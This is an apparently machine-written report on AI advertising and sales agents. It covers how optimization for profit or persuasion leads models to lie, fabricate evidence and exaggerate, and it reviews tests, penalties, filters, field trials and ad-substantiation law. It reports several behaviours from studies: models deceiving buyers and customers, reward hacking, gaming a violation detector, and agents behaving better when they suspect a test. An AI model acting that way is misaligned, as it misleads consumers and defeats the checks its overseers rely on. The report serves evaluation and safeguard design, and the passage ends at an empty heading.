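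A reward based on money had a similar effect. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a minimum, and both sent an offer and a message in each round. A judge model scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Training Qwen3-8B on its profit alone lowered its honesty score by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. In the most extreme case, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's maximum, so buyers lost money.

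The trained buyer's price advantage came from its messages, and almost disappeared when the researchers blocked them and left only the offers. The trained seller relied more on aggressive offers. Honesty also fell when the researchers moved the trained models to goods in higher price ranges.

Both teams used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its earlier version. Meta also used one to train AdLlama. At the strengths the two teams used, the penalty did not prevent the drift.

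Developers do not always test whether optimization makes a selling agent mislead buyers. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a selling agent to maximize profit, and it matched or beat far larger models at getting money out of buyers. They measured rule violations, profit and how well the agent matched buyers to products, but they list no measure of honesty. Meta's researchers did not list one for the AdLlama trial either.

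### Deception and hallucination

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model can tell that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if it can't. To separate the two, they collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each one was true. They asked once plainly, outside the game, and once during it, when the judge interrupts the prosecutor and demands a truthful answer.

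Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognize as false. But the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognizing the same fabrications, and all the models did worse in the role of prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore hallucination, and training had weakened the models' ability to notice it.

If an advertiser asks the agent to check its own ads for false claims, this evidence suggests that the answers become less reliable as the agent becomes more persuasive, and are least reliable while it is still in its role as a seller. Under a duty of substantiation, the advertiser lacks evidence for a false claim whether or not the agent knew it was false. The agent's knowledge matters more for the remedy, since teaching the models to recognize invented claims barely reduced their use of misleading tactics.

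### Larger models and real readers

These training experiments are limited because they use small models and have other models play the audience. The simulated shoppers see only the text they are given, so the seller faces no penalty for inventing details. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might punish fabrication.

There is some evidence from real people, though it concerns politics rather than shopping. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. This suggests that inaccuracy doesn't reliably make a message less persuasive, though shoppers may be quicker to react to it because they can return a product that doesn't match its advertising.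 It doesn't prove that the inaccurate claims were what persuaded people, because a model that makes more factual claims may simply get more of them wrong.

Optimization can also fail to persuade real people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read political texts from models at different stages of training. Training on persuasive arguments produced a moderate gain of about 0.3 standard deviations over the previous stage. A further stage, similar to AdLlama's training on pairs of ads, taught the model to favor the arguments that had moved people most, but it added almost nothing. The researchers did not measure accuracy.

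Larger models also mislead, even without any training on sales. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five such models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When only one side knew both sides' price limits, the better-informed model scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, well below the score for staying silent without lying. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 could accept $1.29 but presented $1.95 as a fair price. Yet the better-informed side usually got the smaller share of the gain, partly because it opened less aggressively and conceded more. Models may therefore pick up misleading habits in their general training, before anyone rewards them for misleading.

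Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analyzed 2,583 emails from simulations in which 13 leading models ran competing vending machine businesses for a year. The instructions were to run the business profitably and did not mention honesty. Of the emails, 12.6 percent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices, and false claims were the most common. Models that made more money were neither more nor less likely to send such emails. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times higher when the sender was running low on stock.

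These emails went to other businesses, and none of the models had trained on the results, so the study cannot show how far a leading model would drift toward misleading claims in an ad campaign. None of the experiments trained a model that large on sales. But Li and colleagues' findings count against the idea that only small models make false claims when trying to make money.

### A test before deployment

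A company can run its own version of these experiments before it deploys an advertising agent. This resembles pre-clearance, except that the company approves the agent's error rate instead of the text of an ad.

The test starts with complete fact sheets. El and Zou's product descriptions were incomplete. One, for a smartwatch, contained only text about Amazon's policy on refurbished goods, so a judge with only that description could not tell whether a claim that the battery lasts two days was true. A fact sheet should state what the product can do, what it can't do and what nobody has tested. For walking boots, it might say that they stay dry in light rain, leak in standing water and have not been tested in snow. The program can then sort each claim in an ad as supported by the sheet, contradicted by it or missing from it. Claims missing from the sheet count as unsupported.

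A firm with few products could make enough fact sheets by using the method from the house-selling task. Each of the five features can be present, absent or unmentioned, which gives 3^5 = 243 combinations. Removing those with no attractive features leaves 211 houses. A boot maker could vary the facts about fictional boots in the same way.

The company then has the agent write ads for the same products before and after optimization, with the same instructions. These products should not appear in the optimization. It helps to train a control version on pitches picked at random instead of on the winners. If the control misleads just as much, the cause is the extra training rather than the shoppers' choices. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, so they can't rule out that extra training alone caused the effect in Qwen.

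Many agents never retrain their model and only keep the ads that perform best. For these agents, the before-and-after comparison is between all the drafts and the ads that survive, with the surviving ads weighted by how many people see them. Other agents rewrite their ads in response to sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests this case by having a model play a merchant who revises a product listing over several rounds. In each round the model sees the product's true features, its rivals' listings, and its own sales and star rating, and it can add or remove claims. Because the true features are on record, a program can count the false claims in each round. Li and colleagues' result on low stock is a reason to include rounds in which sales are poor.

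A judge model should list the specific facts an ad claims so they can be checked against the fact sheet, rather than simply decide whether the ad is misleading. Wei and colleagues found that judges were unreliable when they looked for fabrication directly, but did better when they first listed the specific facts in an argument, such as names, objects, dates and numbers, and matched them to the evidence. Li and colleagues used ordinary code to do the matching against their simulation's records. They left out claims about cash balances because the balance changed during the day, which made honest statements look false. Prices and stock levels in ads also change, so the fact sheet needs to record when each figure applied.

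The judge itself also needs testing. El and Zou compared theirs with human labels on 20 pitches. It caught eight of the ten misleading ones and wrongly flagged none of the ten honest ones. That sounds good, but ten honest pitches can't show whether the judge wrongly flags none in a hundred or two in a hundred, and at such low rates the difference is crucial. If s is the share of misleading pitches that the judge catches and f is the share of honest pitches that it wrongly flags, then:

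true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Llama's measured rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. If the judge catches 80 percent of misleading pitches and never flags an honest one, the true relative rise is 14 percent. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest pitches, the true relative rise is 25 percent. If it wrongly flags 2 percent, the true rate more than doubles, from 0.36 to 0.77 percent. The absolute rise is about 0.4 percentage points in all three cases. Because the relative change in a rare event can depend mostly on the judge's mistakes, the company should always look at the absolute rates as well.

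The company can be reasonably sure that the judge wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of honest ads if it tests about 300 honest ads and the judge flags none of them. People should label these ads without seeing the judge's answers, and the sample should include ads written after optimization. Wei and colleagues' check of 30 games met neither condition. The annotators reviewed verdicts that the judge had already given, and the games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misleading tactics, not from the models that had learned to invent six claims per game.

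A second judge from a different developer is a useful safeguard. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used one to rescore 11,760 negotiations. It ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order as the first judge did, but its absolute scores differed, so a company should use the same judge before and after optimization.

The company needs more ads to detect a smaller change. The figures below give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards.

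| Misleading ads before | Misleading ads after | Ads needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 |

With 1,024 pitches from each version, El and Zou could reliably detect only about a doubling of the rate. Confirming a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent would take about 36,000 pitches from each. Running the judge three times on the same pitches does not help, because it reduces only the judge's inconsistency. None of the ads has to run, so this costs little compared with a live test that needs 2 million impressions per variation.

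The company can also make the simulated shoppers more realistic by giving some of them the fact sheet, letting others return a product that disappoints them, and leaving the rest with only the ad. If the agent drifts just as far toward misleading claims when shoppers can check them, the cause is probably the training rather than a gullible audience. If it drifts only when shoppers can't check, the company knows to take the most care with products whose qualities buyers cannot judge for themselves.

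The results should include the sales gain as well as the error rates. If optimization did not improve sales, as with Qwen, finding no increase in misleading ads is weak evidence about what a more successful round would do. The company should also decide before the test how large an increase in the share of misleading ads would stop the launch. A rise of 0.32 percentage points may look acceptable to a shop with 50 ads, but it means 3,200 more misleading ads on a platform with a million.

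Counting false claims measures only part of what changes when a model tries to sell, so an agent could pass a fact check and still put heavy pressure on customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared models' descriptions of books they had to promote with their descriptions of other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for the promoted books, while outright fabrication was only 3 points more common.

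### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognizes a test could write more carefully than it would for real customers. A low rate of false claims in the test would then be poor evidence of how the agent writes in the market.

One common way to monitor an AI model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A company should therefore check an ad against the fact sheet even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless.

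Part of the drift toward misleading ads comes from selection by clicks, which works the same way whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. An agent that writes more carefully during a test could still hide the problem, because the software would have fewer misleading claims to choose from.

Fictional products supply known facts to check the ads against, but they also make the test easier to recognize, because a model may notice that the products don't exist. To make the test more realistic, the company can mix in briefs from its own past campaigns, send them through the same software as live work and remove any wording that mentions a test. After launch, it can run the same judge on a sample of live ads for the same kinds of product. If those ads contain clearly more unsupported claims than the test ads did, the test result no longer justifies keeping the agent running.

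## Training and instructing an agent to stay truthful

If an agent fails a pre-launch test, the company can try to change its behavior by telling it not to mislead people, training it on honest examples, penalizing misleading text, or blocking such text before a customer sees it. Wei and colleagues tried the instruction and training options on the same small models that had learned to invent evidence in court, so their results show what each option adds.

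### Instructions and clean examples

The prosecutor's original instructions had only one line requiring honesty. Wei and colleagues kept that line and defined 31 tactics the model was allowed to use and 11 "misaligned" tactics it must never use. Some of the forbidden tactics are distortive, such as inventing or misquoting evidence or presenting rumor as fact. Others are coercive, such as dictating the verdict or misstating the burden of proof.

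Before any reinforcement learning, this guidance reduced misaligned tactics per game by 6.2 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on examples without such tactics helped more. The researchers had a model argue 200 of the cases, kept 614 games that contained no misaligned tactics and trained the prosecutor to imitate them. When the prosecutor learned from its own games, the reductions were 19.2 percent for the smaller model and 27.2 percent for the larger one. With games from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, they were 45.1 and 16.4 percent.

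The researchers then trained all the models to raise the juror's belief in guilt, and most of the improvement disappeared within 100 steps. Only the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat cleaner than the rest. In some games, the model correctly listed the prohibited tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech to the juror. An advertiser that writes "never exaggerate" in the brief and then trains an agent on whatever gets the most clicks is relying on the same weak protection.

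AI models lie far more often when they are instructed to mislead than when they only have an incentive to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents for companies that preferred not to give customers what they were owed, such as a refund to their card. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed. With only a business incentive to refuse, the models lied in about a quarter of cases on average. When their instructions told them to deny the claim and invent an explanation, they lied in about 69 percent. A company that reviews an agent's ads but not its instructions could miss the reason the ads are misleading.

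The choice of model made an even bigger difference. GPT-5.5 did not lie in any of the scored cases, with or without the instruction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of them without being told to. But GPT-5.5 was one of the models that misled the other side in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiments, so honesty about refunds does not guarantee honesty in selling. General safety training does not guarantee it either. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on human ratings, the usual way to make an assistant safe, and found that they were still deceptive 43 percent of the time on average.

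Fine-tuning for honesty reduced lying in the customer service test. The researchers sampled several replies, kept the best ones by an honesty score and trained the model on those. El and Zou used the same kind of selection to train for sales. Training for the company's preferred outcome did not significantly increase lying, which is evidence against the idea that every business reward makes an agent dishonest. However, these training runs covered only a few open models and used fairly little data.

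### Penalties for misleading tactics

A penalty changes the reward itself. Wei and colleagues had a judge model check each game for the 11 misaligned tactics and subtracted a penalty from the original reward, which was based on the rise in the juror's belief:

reward = original reward − 0.3 × number of different misaligned tactics used

The skeptical juror starts with a belief of 0.1, so the most a prosecutor can gain is 0.9. Three misaligned tactics would cancel out even that gain. Using one benefits the prosecutor only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3.

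After 200 steps, the smaller model used 56.7 percent fewer misaligned tactics per game, and the larger one used 55.3 percent fewer. Models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples did better, with reductions of 72.1 and 60.5 percent. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

The penalty reduced the gain in persuasiveness. With the penalty alone, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3 and 26.0 percent during training, compared with about 76 and 132 percent under the original reward in half as many steps. Starting from clean examples recovered part of the loss, especially for the larger model, whose gain rose to 48.5 percent. Clean examples followed by a penalty therefore gave the best combination of honesty and persuasion, although the examples did little lasting good by themselves.

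Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, and distortion proved harder to remove. This is a problem for advertisers, because the duty of substantiation covers invented and distorted facts. One possible reason is that a judge can spot an order to the juror from the words alone, but has to check an invented fact against the evidence. The formula also has a loophole, because it penalizes each kind of tactic only once, however often the prosecutor uses it. A prosecutor loses 0.3 points for inventing one piece of evidence and loses no more for inventing another five. A company that trains an advertising agent could close this loophole by penalizing every unsupported claim.

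The penalty also depends on which tactics someone chose to forbid. Wei and colleagues classify time pressure and appeals to scarcity as legitimate, so a seller trained with their list would lose no points for hurrying a buyer. The model that assigned the penalties also measured the results, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the seller using tactics that the model doesn't detect.

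Sellers may lose few sales by giving up pressure. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated phone sales to reluctant buyers. In one experiment, a manager who relied on authority and urgency, and could offer larger discounts, took over conversations that were going badly. The share of conversations that ended in a purchase was 0.8 percentage points lower than in the standard set-up. Simulated buyers are weak evidence about real ones, but the result gives no reason to think that pressure increased sales.

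Training the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at telling true from false but had little effect on their tactics. The training set mixed real evidence, reworded evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and claims that the models had invented. The penalty reduced the tactics but did not much improve the models' ability to recognize a fabrication. These results suggest using a good detector as a separate check that can stop an ad.

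### When a legal limit becomes a price

The Chinese search company Baidu uses a similar reward in live advertising. Its researchers designed *RELATE*, a system that writes search ads. They first defined the goal as maximizing conversions per impression, with every text required to meet minimum standards for quality and variety. Because that problem was hard to solve directly, they "softened" the requirements into terms of a single reward, alongside predicted conversions.

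The quality terms cover length, format, relevance, factual correctness and risk, which includes exaggerated or misleading claims. Most score the whole text, but for banned words and overused phrases, the system subtracts points at the exact word or phrase, so the model gets a clear signal about what to change.

Replacing a firm limit with a penalty lets an agent break the limit when the profit is high enough. Suppose "Walk further this winter" sells six pairs of boots per 10,000 impressions, and "Guaranteed never to leak", for which the firm has no evidence, sells nine. A firm limit rules out the second headline, however well it sells. If an unsupported claim instead lowers a headline's score by two sales, the second headline scores seven and beats the first, which scores six.

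The firm could raise the penalty to four sales, but it would have to know in advance how much a false claim could earn. The losses in Rao and Wang's four cases varied so widely that the firm could easily guess wrong. Imperfect detection also lowers the effective penalty. If the checker misses half of all unsupported claims, a penalty of four sales averages only two, and the agent again scores higher by including the guarantee.

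Baidu's researchers added the rewards one at a time, which shows the tension between them. The table gives each version's results after 150 training steps. The quality score combines correctness, relevance and risk. A model predicted the conversion rates, so they don't measure actual sales.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per impression | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
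| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Correctness, relevance and risk added | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Some penalties moved to single words and phrases | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but sharply lowered quality. Rewarding quality reversed much of both changes, so the system Baidu deployed had less than half of the highest predicted conversion rate. Some of the highest rate probably came from reward hacking and would not have led to real sales.

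In live use, RELATE still raised conversions per impression by 9.19 percent over the oldest system. That system's successor, which RELATE replaced, had already gained 5.25 percent, so RELATE improved on it by about 3.7 percent. The share of texts that passed Baidu's automated risk check rose from 73.00 percent with the oldest system to 82.70 percent with its successor and 93.98 percent with RELATE. The successor already cleaned up its texts after writing them, so training with a penalty for violations made the texts safer than cleanup alone had.

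About one text in 17 still fails the check. If the platform blocks every text that fails, the soft limit only affects how many drafts are wasted. Otherwise, customers see ads that the platform's own system flagged as risky. A soft limit helps teach an agent to write better drafts, but a firm limit has to apply before an ad is published.

### Rewriting rejected ads

The Chinese technology company Tencent has automated the repair of video ads that fail such a check. Its system, described in *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), extracts the speech and on-screen text, rewrites the sentences that broke a rule, records the new lines in an imitation of the speaker's voice, and reassembles the video. Human editors could not keep up, because platforms reject millions of ads a day.

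In the final stage of training, the reward for a rewrite was:

reward = 0.1 × format + 5 × compliance + compliance × (0.4 × few edits + 0.5 × coherence)

Compliance is 1 if the new text passes Tencent's violation detector and 0 if it fails. A text that fails earns at most 0.1 points, no matter how well it reads or how close it stays to the original. A text that passes earns at least 5. Under this formula, unlike Baidu's reward, quality elsewhere cannot make up for a violation.

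A model trained with a strict reward still doesn't always comply. On 1,000 test ads, 85.5 percent of the rewrites passed the detector, and 81 percent both passed and read well. The rate was lowest for misleading exaggeration, at 76 percent. A version trained only to comply passed 89.9 percent of the time, but changed about 11 sentences or clauses per ad instead of 7.5. In a three-day live test, advertisers accepted the final system's rewrites 21 percent more often than those of a simpler model.

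The more serious weakness is that the detector that supplied the reward also judged whether the rewrite was compliant, and it checks wording, not evidence. One of the paper's sample violations is a claim that a course helped 5,000 students pass an exam. Changing "5,000" to "many" might satisfy the detector, but the school would still need evidence that its course helped them pass.

The system also aims to keep the advertiser's original message. If that message was misleading, a successful rewrite may mislead just as much in words that are harder to catch. The system was trained partly on comparisons of failed and successful rewrites of the same ad, to learn what gets past the detector. An accepted rewrite therefore doesn't prove that the claim is sound. The advertiser should first find out whether the original sentence broke a rule about wording or lacked evidence.

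### Catalog data and output filters

Other safeguards work outside the model's training, so they don't depend on whether the agent has learned to prefer honest tactics. Grounding gives the agent current facts, usually by looking up the relevant catalog entries before the agent writes. An output filter then checks the finished text and blocks anything that contradicts the data.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes Javo, a sales agent that chats with visitors to the websites of online stores, hotels and service companies. Javo looks up products, availability, prices and policies in data that the system refreshes every 24 hours, and its instructions tell it to state only facts from that data. Before a reply appears, a filter checks prices, discounts and policy statements against the site's data.

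Filters work best on claims that have a matching entry in a database. Software can easily reject "15% off" if the store offers no such discount. "These boots will keep you dry all winter" is harder to check, because it rarely corresponds to a single entry. The data can also be out of date or wrong, and the filter will let through any error that the agent copies from it. Making the data reliable is a separate task. One way to do it is to keep a claims register, which lists approved claims with the evidence for each.

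Javo also learned limits during training. Its developers trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on real sales conversations, then on 190,000 pairs of replies in which a step toward a sale had followed the preferred reply. They mixed in 34,000 examples that taught it not to invent discounts or product claims, to admit to being an AI, and to hand the conversation over to a person on request.

Tannenbaum tested the effect of those constraint examples by training a version without them. On a sales benchmark scored from 0 to 10, that version got 7.13 and the full version 7.01, a difference small enough to be chance. On a test of following store policy, the full version scored 73 percent, the original Qwen model 65 percent, and the version without the examples 58 percent. Sales training without the examples therefore made the agent worse at following rules, and including them more than made up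 for the loss. These scores come from simulated customers, and Tannenbaum did not try the version without the examples on real ones.

### Evidence from real customers

An agent can sell more without misleading customers more, but few field experiments have measured both. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments that a large international online store ran in 2023 and 2024. In one, about 44,600 shoppers with questions before buying got either an AI chatbot or an automatic message that no service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent, and neither returns nor customer ratings got worse.

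Much of that gain may come from answering people's questions at all, since the comparison group got no answers. The store did not give the researchers the chat transcripts, so they could not check whether the answers were true. Returns and ratings reveal only the deceptions that customers notice. The researchers found no detectable sales gain in the two experiments closest to advertising, which used AI to write phone notifications and titles for Google ads. An advertiser that sees no gain may be tempted to optimize harder. One of the researchers worked for the store, and two others were consultants to it.

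Tannenbaum's trial of Javo did check what the agent told people. From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, Javo, or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some sites also had a group served by human staff. The two AI agents used the same catalog data, tools and filter. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no agent (95 percent interval 5.1 to 14.9 percent).

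Auditors reviewed 2,000 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent had written the replies. They marked any statement that the site's data for that day did not support. They found such statements in 0.15 percent of Javo's replies and 0.56 percent of the GPT-5.2 agent's. Returns, cancellations and complaints were slightly lower with Javo than with no agent.

About 452,000 visitors chatted with Javo, and a typical conversation had eight messages. If the agent wrote half of them, even the lower rate of 0.15 percent of its replies would mean roughly 2,700 unsupported claims in five months. The rates of two agents with the same safeguards differed almost fourfold, so the choice and training of the model still matter when a filter is in place. The trial can't show how much the catalog data and filter contributed, because no group used an agent without them.

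Javo's behavior is a plausible explanation for its higher sales. It asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82 percent of conversations, compared with 61 percent for the other agent. It also resolved objections in 60 percent, compared with 39 percent. Both are honest ways to sell, but Tannenbaum did not vary them at random and so cannot prove that they caused the extra sales.

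There are strong reasons to be cautious about these results. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the websites came through Tannenbaum's business contacts. The paper reports no outside statistical review or external ethics approval. It also reports no registration of the study, even though one appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan".

The criterion for judging Javo no worse than human sales staff also changed. Under the plan, Javo could fall at most 10 percent behind them in conversions, but the results use a limit of 7 percent. Javo meets both limits, since the low end of its interval was only 5 percent behind. Still, the unexplained change suggests that the plan was not firmly fixed.

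Javo earned 10.0 percent more revenue per visitor than no agent and 16.9 percent more than the GPT-5.2 agent. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue per visitor by about 6 percent compared with leaving the site alone, and the paper does not explain why. If something in the set-up impaired that agent's performance, its higher rate of unsupported claims may also be a poor guide to how other models would do.

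The company froze Javo on April 24, 2026, a week before the trial began, and did not train it on the new conversations. This is the trial's biggest gap as evidence about agents that keep learning from their sales. The trial supports the view that a model optimized for sales can stay close to the catalog for five months if it also learns limits. It did not test whether those limits would hold through repeated rounds of training on whatever sold best, the condition under which Wei and colleagues' instructions and examples stopped working.

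## Holding evidence for every claim

Training can make an agent write fewer unsupported claims, but Javo still made some even with training and a filter that checked its replies against the catalog. Under advertising law, the advertiser must have evidence for the claims in its ads, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

### How much evidence is enough

The US rule dates from 1972, when the FTC ruled on Pfizer's ads for Un-Burn, a sunburn product. Pfizer promised in a television commercial that Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". It had tested the product's safety on people, but had not tested before the campaign whether the product relieved their pain. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, the company's efficacy tests relied on injecting the active ingredient into guinea pigs, which was poor evidence about a product that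 people rub on their skin.

The FTC held that a company acts unfairly if it makes a product claim without a "reasonable basis", even if the claim turns out to be true. It reasoned that a manufacturer can test a product once for everybody, while each buyer would have to find out for themselves. Armstrong, in *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, quotes the FTC's conclusion that a consumer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble". Armstrong is deputy director of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body.

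The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation (1984) lists six factors, and the table applies them to two claims an agent might write for the walking boots.

| Factor | "Keeps feet dry in light rain" | "Prevents ankle sprains" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Performance, which buyers can check on a wet day | Health, which buyers cannot check, because they never learn why an ankle held |
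| Product | Ordinary footwear | The same boots, sold as protection against injury |
| Harm if the claim is false | Wet socks and a wasted $120 | A walker with a weak ankle trusts the boots and gets hurt |
| Benefit if the claim is true | Drier walks | Fewer injuries |
| Cost of the evidence | Low | High |
| What experts would expect | A water test on the finished boot | A trial that compares injuries in these boots and in others |

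A small firm could afford the water test but probably not the trial. The FTC takes cost into account so that useful information still reaches buyers, but a high cost doesn't entitle a company to make the claim without evidence.

The 1973 note argued that an advertiser could weigh all these factors, only for the FTC to weigh them again and reach the opposite result. This objection is fair, and automation makes it more pressing. A program can check whether a test report exists, but a person has to judge whether the report is good enough for the claim.

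Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for a federal appeals court in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, explained that an ad that mentions proof has to meet a further standard. If the ad cites a specific kind of support, the advertiser must have that support. If it uses a general phrase such as "medically proven", the advertiser must have enough evidence to convince scientists in the field. An agent can therefore raise the standard by adding a word or two. Information from the boot maker's supplier might be enough to support "keeps feet dry in light rain", but the boot maker would need test results if the agent added "tests prove it".

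POM sold pomegranate juice and had spent over $35 million sponsoring more than a hundred studies. It advertised a 30 percent decrease in arterial plaque, based on a study of 19 patients. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then randomly assigned people to juice or a placebo and found no significant difference. POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure without mentioning either trial. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the ads were deceptive. It agreed that POM needed at least one randomized controlled trial on humans before claiming to treat or prevent a disease, but rejected the FTC's blanket demand for two.

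The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which its staff published in 2022, covers more claims than the POM decision, in which the FTC declined to decide how much support general health claims need. Under the guidance, claims about health benefits will generally need randomized trials. It doesn't have the force of law, but a company that advertises a health benefit can expect the FTC to use it as a starting point.

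Rules in Europe differ mainly in when an advertiser must have the evidence. The UK's CAP Code, the advertising industry's own code for non-broadcast ads, resembles the US rule. Marketers must hold documentary evidence before publication for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective. If they don't, the Advertising Standards Authority may treat the claim as misleading. Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies once proceedings have begun. It requires that courts or authorities be able to demand evidence for a factual claim where appropriate, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. It does not require the evidence to have existed when the ad ran. A trader who tests a product only after an authority asks for evidence might therefore satisfy Article 12, but would already have broken the US and UK rules.

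### Working out what an ad claims

An advertiser has to know what an ad claims before it can look for evidence. Express claims are stated outright, and readers infer implied claims. The FTC looks at the "net impression", the message that the text, pictures, charts and product name convey together. An ad makes a claim if at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be likely to take that claim from it. If an ad has several reasonable interpretations, the advertiser needs evidence for each.

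The FTC's health guidance gives the example of an ad with the true claim that 90 percent of cardiologists take a certain vitamin. A survey of cardiologists would support that claim, but readers will probably conclude that the vitamin is good for the heart, and the survey is no evidence for that.

A single word, such as "always" or "seamlessly", can also add a broad claim to an ad. One company advertised a smart refrigerator with AI that "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners "always know" what is inside. It recognized only 37 foods, only in the main compartment, and only if they were unpackaged or in clear containers. The company agreed to drop the claims after a NAD case, Mon reports in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*. In another case, Microsoft advertised that its Copilot assistant worked "seamlessly" across a user's data. NAD took this to mean uninterrupted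 work with fewer manual steps, and recommended that Microsoft disclose where users still had to do steps by hand.

Vague hedges do not remove a company's need for evidence. POM's later ads called its studies "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", but the FTC found that such words put a positive spin on the research and did not warn readers about its limits. The FTC takes the same view of "may" and "helps". An agent told to soften any claim the company can't support will probably use these words.

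Some exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, needs no evidence because reasonable buyers do not take it literally. In a 1963 case, a seller advertised an inflatable swimming aid, worn inside a bathing suit, as "invisible" and claimed it made the wearer "unsinkable". The FTC considered "invisible" too far-fetched to act on but found "unsinkable" deceptive because a swimmer might well rely on it. Courts have also accepted words like "amazing", "perfect" and "wonderful" as puffery.

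The line between puffery and objective claims is thin, and an agent will tend to move toward it. If a filter removes its objective claims, the agent has only superlatives to compete with. "The best boots you'll ever own" is probably puffery, but a laboratory could test the comparison "drier than any other boot."

### Three ads for a watch case

El and Zou give an example of how an ad can move from one kind of claim to another. The same model wrote about a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch before training and after each of their two training methods.

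| Version | What the ad offers | Kind of claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | "Protect your Garmin Fenix 5X", with no material named | Objective: the case fits this watch and protects it | The dimensions, and some basis for the protection |
| After rejection fine-tuning | "Made from high-quality materials" | Probably puffery on its own | None, unless the rest of the ad gives it a specific meaning |
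| After text feedback | "Soft and flexible silicone material" | Objective and express | A specification or other reliable record of the material |

El and Zou place "high-quality materials" in a gray area because the phrase may inflate buyers' expectations without being demonstrably false. Context could turn it into a claim that needs evidence. If it appeared next to a picture of a watch surviving a fall onto concrete, it would imply that the case withstands such falls, and the seller would need a drop test to support that claim.

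They call the silicone detail a fabrication because the product description never mentions the material. But the description does not rule silicone out, and silicone is common in watch accessories, so the claim may be true.

The ad fails the US test even if the case is silicone. Under the FTC's policy statement, a firm must "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis before it publishes a claim. The model had only the description to work from, so it guessed. A model that guesses would also write "silicone" for a case made of hard plastic, and a reader couldn't tell from the two ads which was correct.

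If the seller has a supplier's specification on file that lists silicone, it possesses the evidence, but neither the agent nor anyone else relied on it. If the seller has no such document and tests the case only after a complaint, the test doesn't undo the violation. It can still help, because the FTC often considers it inappropriate to bring an action once later evidence proves a claim true, and the agency can also order a narrower remedy. If the case is silicone, the seller would therefore probably escape a penalty, but only because the guess happened to be correct.

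### Why the rule suits machine-written ads

The FTC judges an ad by what consumers understand from it, regardless of what the marketer intended, so nobody has to decide whether a model lied or hallucinated.

A regulator can challenge a claim without proving it false. If an agent runs 1,000 ad variations, disproving each claim might take an investigator hundreds of product tests, but demanding the evidence takes one letter. The FTC used to send such demands to whole industries at once. It stopped because these "rounds" were expensive and achieved little, and it now makes private requests to individual companies. A company that never receives one can run unsupported claims for years, so oversight depends heavily on companies checking their own claims.

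The duty also falls on the business that can most easily get the facts. This works well when a manufacturer advertises its own boots, but a reseller may have only the manufacturer's description, and a platform's agent may have only the reseller's web page. Either can ask for the specification or leave the material out of the ad, as the untrained model did.

### Building a claims register

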